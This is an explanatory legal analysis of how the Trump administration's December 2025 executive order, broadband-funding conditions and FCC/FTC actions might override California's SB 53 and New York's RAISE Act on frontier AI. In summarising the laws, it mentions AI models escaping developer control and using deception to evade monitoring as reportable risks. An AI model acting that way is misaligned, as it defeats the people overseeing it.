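# Federal efforts to override California's and New York's frontier AI laws

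## The two state laws and the December 2025 executive order

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and only a few companies have the money and computing power to train them. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December. Both laws require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. When the states acted, Congress had passed no statute on the catastrophic risks of frontier models.

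President Donald Trump's administration regards much state regulation of AI as holding back American companies. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge, penalise or displace state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. Whether the agencies can do this to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act depends on what the two laws require and what power a president has over state statutes.

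### What the two laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that gave the RAISE Act its present form, use the same computation and revenue thresholds. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties.

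The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and a chatbot's effect on one vulnerable user fall outside the definition.

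Both laws require a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. It must cover, among other things, the capability thresholds at which a model might become dangerous, the precautions for models that reach them, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the risks of models used only internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. California's law requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York's requires a detailed account of how it "handles" them.

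Under both laws, companies write their own frameworks, and neither law sets a level of safety that a model must reach before release. Both legislatures noted in their findings that the major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, but a state attorney general can now seek a penalty from a company that departs from its own framework.

Before or when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, every frontier developer must also publish a short transparency report giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much third parties were involved. Developers may publish this information in a system card, the technical report that companies commonly release alongside a model. They may redact trade secrets and material that bears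 on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

The two laws also share a definition of a critical safety incident. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
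- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test built to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the deception item can arise before anyone has suffered harm. California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours, which can start as soon as they learn facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. In both states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Incident reports sent to the state offices are exempt from public-records requests, as are the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers must submit, by default every three months.

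Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

The laws differ in some secondary provisions. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks from retaliation when they report dangers or violations, and lets them go to court; the amended RAISE Act has no such provision. The RAISE Act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement listing its owners and contacts and has paid its share of the supervising office's costs. This is the closest either law comes to requiring a licence, though the Act sets no safety test for filing.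 The office may also add reporting requirements by rule.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's signature | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million a year | Same |
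| Ordinary incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General; the new office can also fine $1,000 a day over a missing or false disclosure statement |

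In both states, the million-dollar penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must also report incidents, but the penalty sections do not mention such companies.

Much commentary on New York's law describes a text that never took effect. The legislature passed the original bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendment the following March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as a substantial overhaul that closely tracks SB 53. As of October 2026, the codified section reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still had a start date of 1 January 2027. California's law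 took effect earlier, three weeks after Trump signed the order, on the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

Under both laws, the state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then satisfy the state duty by meeting the federal one. SB 53 also provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. This clause changes very little, since the Constitution would produce the same result without it.

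### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by valid federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, divides preemption into express and implied preemption, and implied preemption into field and conflict preemption.

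Express preemption is the simplest kind. A federal statute, or a regulation issued by an agency acting within its powers, explicitly bars states from regulating some matter, and courts then decide how broadly the wording applies. A one-sentence federal provision barring states from requiring AI developers to publish safety frameworks would override much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Field preemption can apply without an express preemption clause. It arises when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive that it leaves no room for state rules, or when the federal interest is dominant enough to exclude them. The Supreme Court has found it in the registration of foreign nationals and in nuclear safety, for example. Before applying it to frontier AI, a court would have to find that comprehensive federal regulation of frontier AI exists.

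Conflict preemption takes two forms. In the first, a company cannot obey both federal and state law, for example if a federal rule forbade a disclosure that California required. In the second, a company can obey both, but the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. The second form is more flexible because it depends so much on how a court describes Congress's purpose.

Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare. California and New York would certainly invoke this presumption, but they could not count on it because the Supreme Court has applied it inconsistently, as Adkins and colleagues document.

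All three kinds of preemption came up in the US Supreme Court's *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), which also bears directly on the legal weight of a president's policy. Kansas had convicted three men who lacked permission to work in the United States for putting other people's Social Security numbers on their tax-withholding forms. The men argued that federal immigration law barred the prosecutions. The Court found no express preemption, because the federal clause they relied on restricted the use of a different form. It found no field preemption, because tax withholding was not part of the federal system for verifying the right to work. And it found no conflict, because the men could have obeyed both sets of laws.

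The remaining argument was that state prosecutions might upset federal enforcement priorities. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to the laws of the United States, not to the "priorities or preferences of federal officers". The Constitution, treaties and valid federal statutes override state law. Federal regulations can also do so, but only if a statute authorizes an agency to make them.

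### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to executive branch officials. It has legal effect only if it draws on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). Judges decide whether a president may act using a test from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Under this test, presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action defies Congress's will.

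An order purporting to suspend SB 53 would do badly on that test. No statute authorises the president to suspend state AI laws, and Congress had just declined to suspend them itself. JD Supra's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* recounts that senators rejected a moratorium in July 2025 and that lawmakers then left similar language out of the annual defence bill. Congress's refusal to legislate does not authorise such an order, though it does not quite prohibit one either.

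*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is a closer precedent. The International Court of Justice had ruled that American courts should review the convictions of 51 Mexican nationals, and President George W. Bush issued a memorandum instructing state courts to comply. As the Congressional Research Service summarises, the Supreme Court held that neither the judgment nor the memorandum was enforceable federal law that could preempt the states' procedural rules. Bush lost even though the case involved a treaty dispute and foreign relations, which gave him a stronger basis for overriding state law than a domestic AI policy does.

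Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the December 2025 order does not purport to preempt any state law. It directs officials to pursue measures that might weaken state laws or lead to their preemption later, but each measure needs legal authority from another source. A lawsuit needs a constitutional provision or federal statute that the state has violated, and a grant condition or agency rule needs a statute that permits it. Courts can also review agency actions taken under an order and set aside any that violate the governing statute. The state laws remain in force in the meantime, so a large developer that ignored SB 53 because of the order alone would have no defence against a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

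### The order's reasons and instruments

In the executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump gave three reasons for acting: state-by-state regulation creates a patchwork of 50 regimes that is hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; state laws increasingly require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models; and some states regulate beyond their own borders, impinging on interstate commerce. The order sets a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". Until Congress enacts one, the administration is to check the "most onerous and excessive" state laws.

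The instruments, with their deadlines, are these:

- **Litigation (Section 3).** The Attorney General had 30 days, until 10 January 2026, to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy.
- **The Commerce review (Section 4).** The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies the onerous ones and those to refer to the task force.
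- **Broadband money (Section 5(a)).** By the same date the Commerce Department had to issue a notice barring states with listed laws from part of the funds of BEAD, the $42 billion federal broadband programme, as far as federal law allows.
- **Other grants (Section 5(b)).** All agencies had to assess, with no deadline, whether they could make discretionary grants conditional on a state's not enacting conflicting AI laws or agreeing not to enforce them.
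- **A federal disclosure standard (Section 6).** Within 90 days of the Commerce Department's publishing its list, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, had to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws.
- **Deceptive practices (Section 7).** The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, had until 11 March 2026 to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.
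- **Legislation (Section 8).** Two White House advisers had to draft, with no deadline, a recommendation to Congress for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws.

Two other parts of the order depend on the Commerce Department's review. The broadband penalty applies to the states on the review's list, and the Federal Communications Commission's deadline period does not begin until the list is published. The task force may sue over a state law whether or not the Commerce Department has named it.

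Section 8 bars the legislative recommendation from proposing to preempt lawful state measures on child safety, on AI computing and data-centre infrastructure (general permitting reforms excepted), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. It also exempts a final category, "other topics as shall be determined". SB 53 and the RAISE Act fit none of the specific categories. Officials could add frontier safety under the final one but are not required to. Bullock notes that the exemptions apply only to the recommendation and do not protect states from a lawsuit under Section 3 or a loss of funds under Section 5.

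### Why the order names Colorado and not California

The order criticises only one state law by name, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". Trump objects that the ban may push a model to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. This objection is to interference with a model's outputs, so it does not apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which regulate what a developer publishes, reports and promises.

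An earlier draft of the order also named California. *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that the White House circulated the draft in November 2025 under the title "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". The text posted as *Rumored Trump EO* calls California's new law "complex and burdensome" and dismisses its premise as a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. It blames such laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning that their backers stoke fear to win rules that suit themselves. The order Trump signed left all of this out.

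Bullock thought the deletion modestly improved SB 53's prospects, moving the chance of federal action against it and similar laws from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". The draft also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with federal policy, and a smaller edit narrowed this to "onerous laws" that conflict with it. An official who wanted to leave out a disclosure law that mostly codifies what companies already do would find some support in the word "onerous".

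The order's operative sections could affect both states' laws. Section 4 still requires the Commerce Department to identify, at a minimum, laws that may compel AI developers to "disclose or report information" in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. That phrase describes the kind of duty that SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose, though it may not have been written with SB 53 in mind, since California has other AI disclosure laws, including one on training data. Section 6 contemplates a federal standard on the same subject as both laws. The deletion is therefore evidence of the White House's priorities in December 2025, but it gives SB 53 no legal protection.

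Even less can be inferred from the order's omission of New York, because the RAISE Act was still a bill awaiting Hochul's decision when the order was issued on 11 December 2025. She signed it eight days later. The amendment that gave the act its present form passed the legislature on 11 March 2026, the day the Commerce Department's list was due.

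## The Commerce Department review and the threat to broadband funding

The Commerce Department missed the 11 March deadline, and it had probably still not published its list of onerous state AI laws by early December 2026. The broadband penalty depends on that list, so neither California nor New York has yet lost BEAD money under the order because of its frontier AI law. The threat remains because publishing the list late would not weaken its effect. Section 9 of the order rules out any right enforceable in court against the government, so nobody can use the order either to challenge the delay or to make Commerce publish.

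### From a listing to a lost grant

Section 4 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, requires Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to consult four White House officials (the president's counsel and the advisers on AI, science and the economy) and then publish an evaluation of "existing State AI laws". He must identify both onerous laws that conflict with the order's policy and laws to refer to the Justice Department's task force. The order does not define "onerous", and its one-sentence policy gives him little basis for deciding whether a law conflicts with it.

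The evaluation must cover at least laws that require AI models to alter their truthful outputs and laws that "may compel" developers or deployers to disclose or report information in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Lutnick may also name state laws that promote innovation.

A referral adds little because the task force can sue without one. Being listed as "onerous", however, puts a state's broadband funding at risk. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, must issue a policy notice making states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment funds", to the maximum extent federal law allows. These funds are for purposes other than building networks, such as teaching people to use the internet.

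It is unclear whether a state would lose money if Commerce identified its law only because of a questionable disclosure requirement. Section 5 penalises states with "onerous AI laws identified pursuant to section 4", which could mean every law the evaluation criticises or only those that Commerce separately finds onerous. A state contesting a penalty would argue for the narrower reading.

### How the two laws measure up

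Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a model to alter its truthful outputs, so Commerce could not list them on that ground. They are more vulnerable on disclosure, since both compel companies to disclose and report information.

The criterion covers only disclosure duties that would violate the Constitution, but the word "may" means Lutnick could identify a law without waiting for a court ruling or being sure that the law is unconstitutional. He would probably target the safety frameworks, because they require a company to publish its own judgements about a disputed risk. Requirements to disclose a model's release date or file a confidential incident report are less promising targets. Judges would decide whether the First Amendment argument is sound, and they would owe Commerce's opinion no deference.

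Commerce could also call a law onerous without finding it unconstitutional. The two laws have a decent defence against that charge. The order's complaint about a patchwork of rules particularly concerns start-ups, while the heaviest duties in both laws apply only to large frontier developers. The laws largely codify what those companies were already doing, and the two texts closely match.

A critic would point to the differences: New York's shorter deadline for incident reports, its filing and payment requirements, and its regulator's power to add reporting duties. If Commerce listed only one of the two laws, the RAISE Act would be the more natural choice. Its start date of 1 January 2027 is unlikely to keep it off the list, since a signed statute is an "existing" law in the ordinary sense even before it takes effect.

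### Who wanted which laws on the list

The RAISE Act also had opponents in Congress. On 19 February 2026, Evans and Langworthy (2026), Republican members of the House from Colorado and New York, wrote to Lutnick asking him to include three measures from their states in the review: Colorado's AI Act, the RAISE Act, and New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to check AI hiring tools for bias. They did not mention SB 53 but said their list was not comprehensive.

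They objected that the RAISE Act imposes annual audits, incident reporting and broad liability, and that it covers any model with a link to New York, even if only part of its development or use takes place there. They argued that this would make the state a "de facto national regulator" and raise serious concerns under the Commerce Clause.

The complaint about New York's reach beyond its borders is a serious one, and the answer depends on the law of interstate commerce. The rest of the letter's description of the Act is out of date. The letter cites the original Assembly bill and, for the audit and liability provisions, a press release from May 2025, a month before the legislature passed that bill. The amended Act requires large developers to review their own frameworks every year and describe their use of outside assessors, which is much less demanding than a compulsory annual audit. It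 also caps penalties and has the attorney general enforce the main duties. Evans and Langworthy could not have known the final text, because the amendment passed three weeks after they wrote, but Lutnick would have to evaluate the law as it now stands.

Other predictions left out frontier safety laws. S&P Global quoted a forecast that the most likely targets included Colorado's law and the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which regulates the collection of fingerprints and face scans.

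### What Commerce and NTIA have published

NTIA announced a delay on 6 March, five days before the deadline. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that the delay affected guidance on how states could spend the remaining money and on which states might be ineligible. Arielle Roth, NTIA's head, said the agency was taking more time to review comments and settle its approach.

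Some websites give false accounts of the Commerce review. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026*, for example, says Commerce published its evaluation on 11 March and named SB 53 as onerous. But on 22 June, the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), a free-market legal group, published a commentary by Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, who wrote that Commerce had yet to publish either the evaluation or the broadband notice. Jung supports federal preemption and would have had reason to welcome a list of onerous state laws.

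Roth's testimony to a House subcommittee eight days later fits this account. According to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026), she said that NTIA had made "no final decision" on the AI notice and that she would not prejudge the outcome of the review. She promised guidance on the remaining funds "this summer".

On 3 September, NTIA instead issued a notice opening a second round of construction grants for homes and businesses that the first round had missed. Neither Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) nor Maynard Nexsen's detailed *Nation's Largest Broadband Grant Program Launches Second Funding Round* (2026) mentions any condition about state AI laws. In Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026), an NTIA spokesperson said guidance on other uses of the funding would follow once the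 agency had a better idea of what the new round would cost.

The timetable allows up to 97 days for settling the list of locations, 90 for bidding and 90 for NTIA's review, so the round could last until about June 2027. NTIA could estimate the cost well before then, and the timetable doesn't prevent it from issuing the AI notice first.

The AI notice had still not been released at the end of September, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). That is the most recent direct confirmation that the notice was unreleased, and Jung's June commentary is the most recent for the evaluation. Press coverage since mid-October has not reported the release of either document.

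Officials have blamed the volume of comments. Jung thought the administration had changed strategy and was now looking to Congress to preempt state laws. Pressure over the money may also have contributed. In the September letter that Roll Call described, six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, asked NTIA to tell states how they could spend the money. An AI condition would invite lawsuits that could delay the money further.

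### How much money is at stake

BEAD has money left because Commerce rewrote the programme's rules in June 2025. NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) blamed the Biden administration for burdens that had raised costs and delayed construction. States then had to run a new selection round that favoured the cheapest bids and dropped the earlier preference for fibre, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*. This round, which the administration calls the "Benefit of the Bargain", left about $21 billion of the $42 billion programme unspent.

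The order's penalty applies to that remainder, not to the construction awards. NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal New York Overview* (2026) gives both figures for New York. For California, the remainder is the total allocation minus the planned awards, both taken from *Resolution T-17920* (2026), a draft by the California Public Utilities Commission, which runs the programme there.

| | California | New York |
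|---|---|---|
| Total BEAD allocation | About $1.86 billion | $664.6 million |
| Construction (deployment) awards | $1.415 billion | $287.2 million |
| Left over | About $445 million | $377.4 million |
| Left over as a share of the total | About 24% | About 57% |
| Date of figures | July 2026 | December 2025 |

Administrative costs may reduce both remainders. California could lose slightly more money, but New York could lose a much larger share of its grant.

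California's remainder grew while NTIA reviewed its plan. Over eight rounds of requested corrections, the state cut its planned awards by about $161 million, mostly by removing locations that no longer qualified and partly by bargaining with providers over price. Without those changes, the remainder would have been about $284 million.

The new construction round should reduce the amount at risk, because money a state spends on building networks is not "non-deployment" money. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that the round could use between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion nationally. According to Maynard Nexsen, NTIA will normally calculate a state's extra funding by multiplying the number of newly eligible locations by the state's average cost per location in the first round. New York's average was $5,421, so every 10,000 new locations there would reduce the money subject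 to the AI penalty by about $54 million.

The construction money itself looks fairly safe from the order. New York has begun a $542 million building plan that includes its $287 million in BEAD awards, according to Telecompetitor's *New York details its $542M broadband plan, including $287M in BEAD awards*. California accepted its award on 3 November 2026, after a dispute over a separate attempt to use BEAD against state law.

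That dispute concerned Condition 50, a clause NTIA had added to the programme's standard grant terms a year earlier. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reports that a state that takes the money must agree not to enforce its own broadband laws, including rules on affordability and net neutrality, against any internet provider that receives BEAD funding. The restriction lasts 14 years and covers future laws too. Advocacy groups urged California to refuse the grant, but the state took the $1.4 billion and wrote to Commerce that the terms were vague and did not override state law. The administration gave the letter little weight, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026).

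Condition 50 does not affect SB 53, which regulates AI developers rather than internet service. But it makes the threat to withhold broadband funding over state AI laws more credible, because NTIA has already shown that it will use broadband grants to restrain state regulation. It also suggests that California might respond to an AI condition by accepting the money and disputing the terms.

For now, the threat to broadband funding gives neither California nor New York much reason to change its AI law. NTIA has not authorised any non-deployment projects since it restructured the programme, so California could not spend the $445 million on them even if it repealed SB 53.

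### Whether the condition would survive in court

The Constitution's Spending Clause allows Congress to attach conditions to the money it gives states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that withheld 5% of highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court required such conditions to be clear enough for states to know what they are accepting, and to have some relation to the purpose of the federal programme. It also warned that a financial inducement could be so strong that it amounted to compulsion.

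Congress wrote the drinking-age condition, but the AI condition comes from a president, so a court would also have to decide whether Congress gave the executive branch the power to impose it. The states have their strongest argument on this question.

In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against an earlier Trump order withholding grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because the president could not withhold the money without authority from Congress. In *New York v. Department of Justice* (2020), the appeals court that covers New York allowed immigration-related conditions on policing grants because it found authority for them in federal statutes. In both courts, the administration would have to find such authority in the BEAD statute.

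The statute lets states spend remaining funds on connecting community institutions such as libraries, mapping, wiring apartment buildings and helping people get online. It also allows "any use determined necessary" by NTIA to further the programme's goals, and NTIA's *Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* page lists other activities at the agency head's discretion. All of this concerns what a state may spend the money on, and a power to approve further uses is not obviously a power to disqualify a state because of a law it passed on another subject. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, made the same objection to Roth in June, arguing that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI".

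The requirement of clear notice also favours the states. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court held that Congress must state a funding condition unambiguously, so that states can choose knowingly whether to accept it. The 2021 infrastructure law that created BEAD contains no indication of an AI condition. When NTIA approved New York's initial plan, it announced in *New York Requested Access to BEAD Funds Totaling Over $664 Million* that money left after construction could go to internet adoption, training and workforce development. The administration could fix part of the problem by publishing its list before offering the money, since each state would then know which of its laws was the obstacle, but Congress would still not have stated the condition clearly.

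The order anticipates the objection that the condition is unrelated to the programme's purpose. It requires NTIA's notice to describe how fragmented AI regulation threatens BEAD-funded construction, the growth of AI applications that need fast networks, and the goal of universal coverage. Courts have not usually required a close fit between a condition and a programme, and a state AI law could conceivably make networks harder to run. But it is hard to see how SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which require a few very large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, would stop a rural household from getting a connection.

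The states' weakest argument is that the funding threat is coercive. The Supreme Court found coercion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), when Congress threatened to withhold all existing Medicaid money from states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. That could have cost a state more than a tenth of its budget. California and New York each spend more than $200 billion a year, so the BEAD remainder is less than 0.25% of either state's annual spending. Losing it would hurt particular programmes but wouldn't force either state to give in.

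The administration's best answer would combine this last point with NTIA's discretion, since Congress let the agency decide how leftover money could best serve the programme. NTIA has approved no non-deployment projects since the restructuring, so a condition announced now would come before states could commit the money to them. A state that disliked the condition could decline the extra money and keep both its AI law and its construction grant. AI services and broadband also support each other, a relationship Roth called "symbiotic" in her testimony. The order calls for the penalty only as far as federal law allows, so NTIA could tailor it to what the statute permits.

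This is a reasonable argument for some condition, but it does not justify the one in the order. Congress itself named several of the permitted uses, and NTIA's power to add more does not imply a power to withhold the uses Congress named from selected states. The order applies its condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", so if federal law does not allow such a disqualification, NTIA has nothing to impose. NTIA might do better with a narrower rule, modelled on Condition 50, barring states from enforcing their AI laws against companies that receive BEAD money. Such a rule would affect SB 53 only where a frontier developer also held a broadband award. Amazon, which develops its own AI models, is due to receive one in California for its satellite service.

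### Other federal grants

Section 5(b) of the order could eventually matter more than BEAD, because it covers every federal agency's discretionary grants. It also does not depend on the Commerce list. Agencies are to consider conditions aimed at any state AI law that conflicts with the order's policy, including one that the task force has challenged in court. A state that already has such a law could keep its eligibility by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts.

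For California, that would mean suspending SB 53 without repealing it. Each agency would need authority under the statute governing its own grant. The legal limits that raise doubts about the BEAD condition would apply to each grant separately, and the results would differ where Congress has given an agency more freedom to choose recipients. A governor who signed such an agreement might also be unable to carry it out, because the attorney general enforces the main duties in both laws, and voters in both states elect that official separately from the governor.

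## Whether existing federal law or agency rules displace the state laws

No federal agency has displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and the two regulators named in the order would have trouble doing so under their existing statutes. The order directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. As of early December 2026, the FCC had probably not opened its proceeding, and the FTC appeared not to have gone beyond a proposal.

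### What the FCC has done

The FCC took an interest in state AI laws before Trump signed the order. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the agency to assess whether those laws interfered with its work under the Communications Act, according to *What's Next for State AI Regulation* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). That September, the FCC published a notice of inquiry about obstacles to building wired networks, and in one paragraph it asked about state and local laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI". It also asked whether it should preempt state laws without waiting for a company to complain, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations*. A notice of inquiry only gathers views, so the FCC would have to follow it with a rule or a formal ruling to bind anyone.

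The order calls for a separate proceeding. The day after Trump signed it, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the agency would start that proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). When later asked whether Congress or the agencies had the authority to preempt state law, Carr did not claim the power for the FCC. "We're open-minded on where that goes," he said, according to FedScoop.

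The FCC's deadline depends on the Commerce Department's list, so Jung's June commentary for WLF described the agency as "in limbo". Carr could start early, but there is no sign that he has. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed the year's main attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed statement by the FTC, not the FCC.

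### Why the FCC would struggle to override the two laws

The Communications Act of 1934 gives the FCC authority over communication by wire and radio, including telephone, broadcast and satellite services. That authority covers some uses of AI. In 2024, the FCC ruled that federal limits on robocalls with artificial voices apply to AI-generated voices. But the Act contains nothing about the safety of AI models, and offering a chatbot over the internet does not make a developer a telecoms carrier.

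Companies that want the FCC to act have pointed to Section 253 of the Communications Act, according to PYMNTS. It bars state and local requirements that prohibit anyone from providing a telecommunications service, or have that effect, and directs the FCC to preempt them. The FCC might be able to use it against a state law that banned the AI software a phone company uses to run its network. It does not apply as well to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because requiring an AI developer to publish a safety framework does not stop anyone from offering phone service. Section 253 also protects competitively neutral state rules that are necessary for public safety and welfare.

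State officials have objected to the inquiry on similar grounds. In December 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing it (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). In later reply comments published by the California Attorney General, a group of states argued that the inquiry's paragraph on AI "reaches far beyond the FCC's authority" and does not give meaningful notice of which laws the agency might preempt.

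Courts have stopped the FCC from overriding state law even on subjects much closer to its usual work than AI. In 2016 an appeals court rejected its attempt to preempt Tennessee and North Carolina laws restricting city-run broadband networks, because Congress had not clearly authorised the agency to interfere with a state's control over its cities.

*Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) is more useful to California and New York. Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from favouring some traffic. The FCC had repealed its own rules and barred states from adopting any. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld most of the repeal but struck down the bar on state rules, reasoning that the FCC cannot preempt state law where it has no authority to regulate. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the appeals court that covers California let the state enforce its own net neutrality law. In *New York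 State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024), the one that covers New York rejected a preemption challenge to a state law requiring cheap broadband for low-income households. States could challenge an FCC order in these courts, although a lottery picks the court if parties promptly file in more than one.

The FCC could reply that AI models are "information services", a category in the Act that includes generating and processing information over telecommunications. In *Charter Advanced Services v. Lange* (2018), a different appeals court held that state regulation of an information service conflicts with a federal policy of leaving such services unregulated. But this argument would fit poorly with the order, because the FCC would be imposing a disclosure standard on AI developers while relying on a policy against regulating them. It would also be putting AI models in a category it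 has little direct power to regulate.

### The FTC's proposal of July 2026

The FTC missed its 11 March deadline and published its proposal on 1 July. The Federal Register lists it as *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and News From The States covered it in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments, which closed on 31 July, and Broadband Breakfast still called the statement "proposed" at the end of November.

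The FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) describes the agency's theory that AI companies have told the public, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to give accurate answers that serve the user's aims. Under this theory, a company that secretly steers its model towards another objective may be deceiving its customers. Ordinary errors caused by the technology's limits do not count as deception. A company can avoid liability by disclosing the steering, but a line buried in its terms of service may not be enough.

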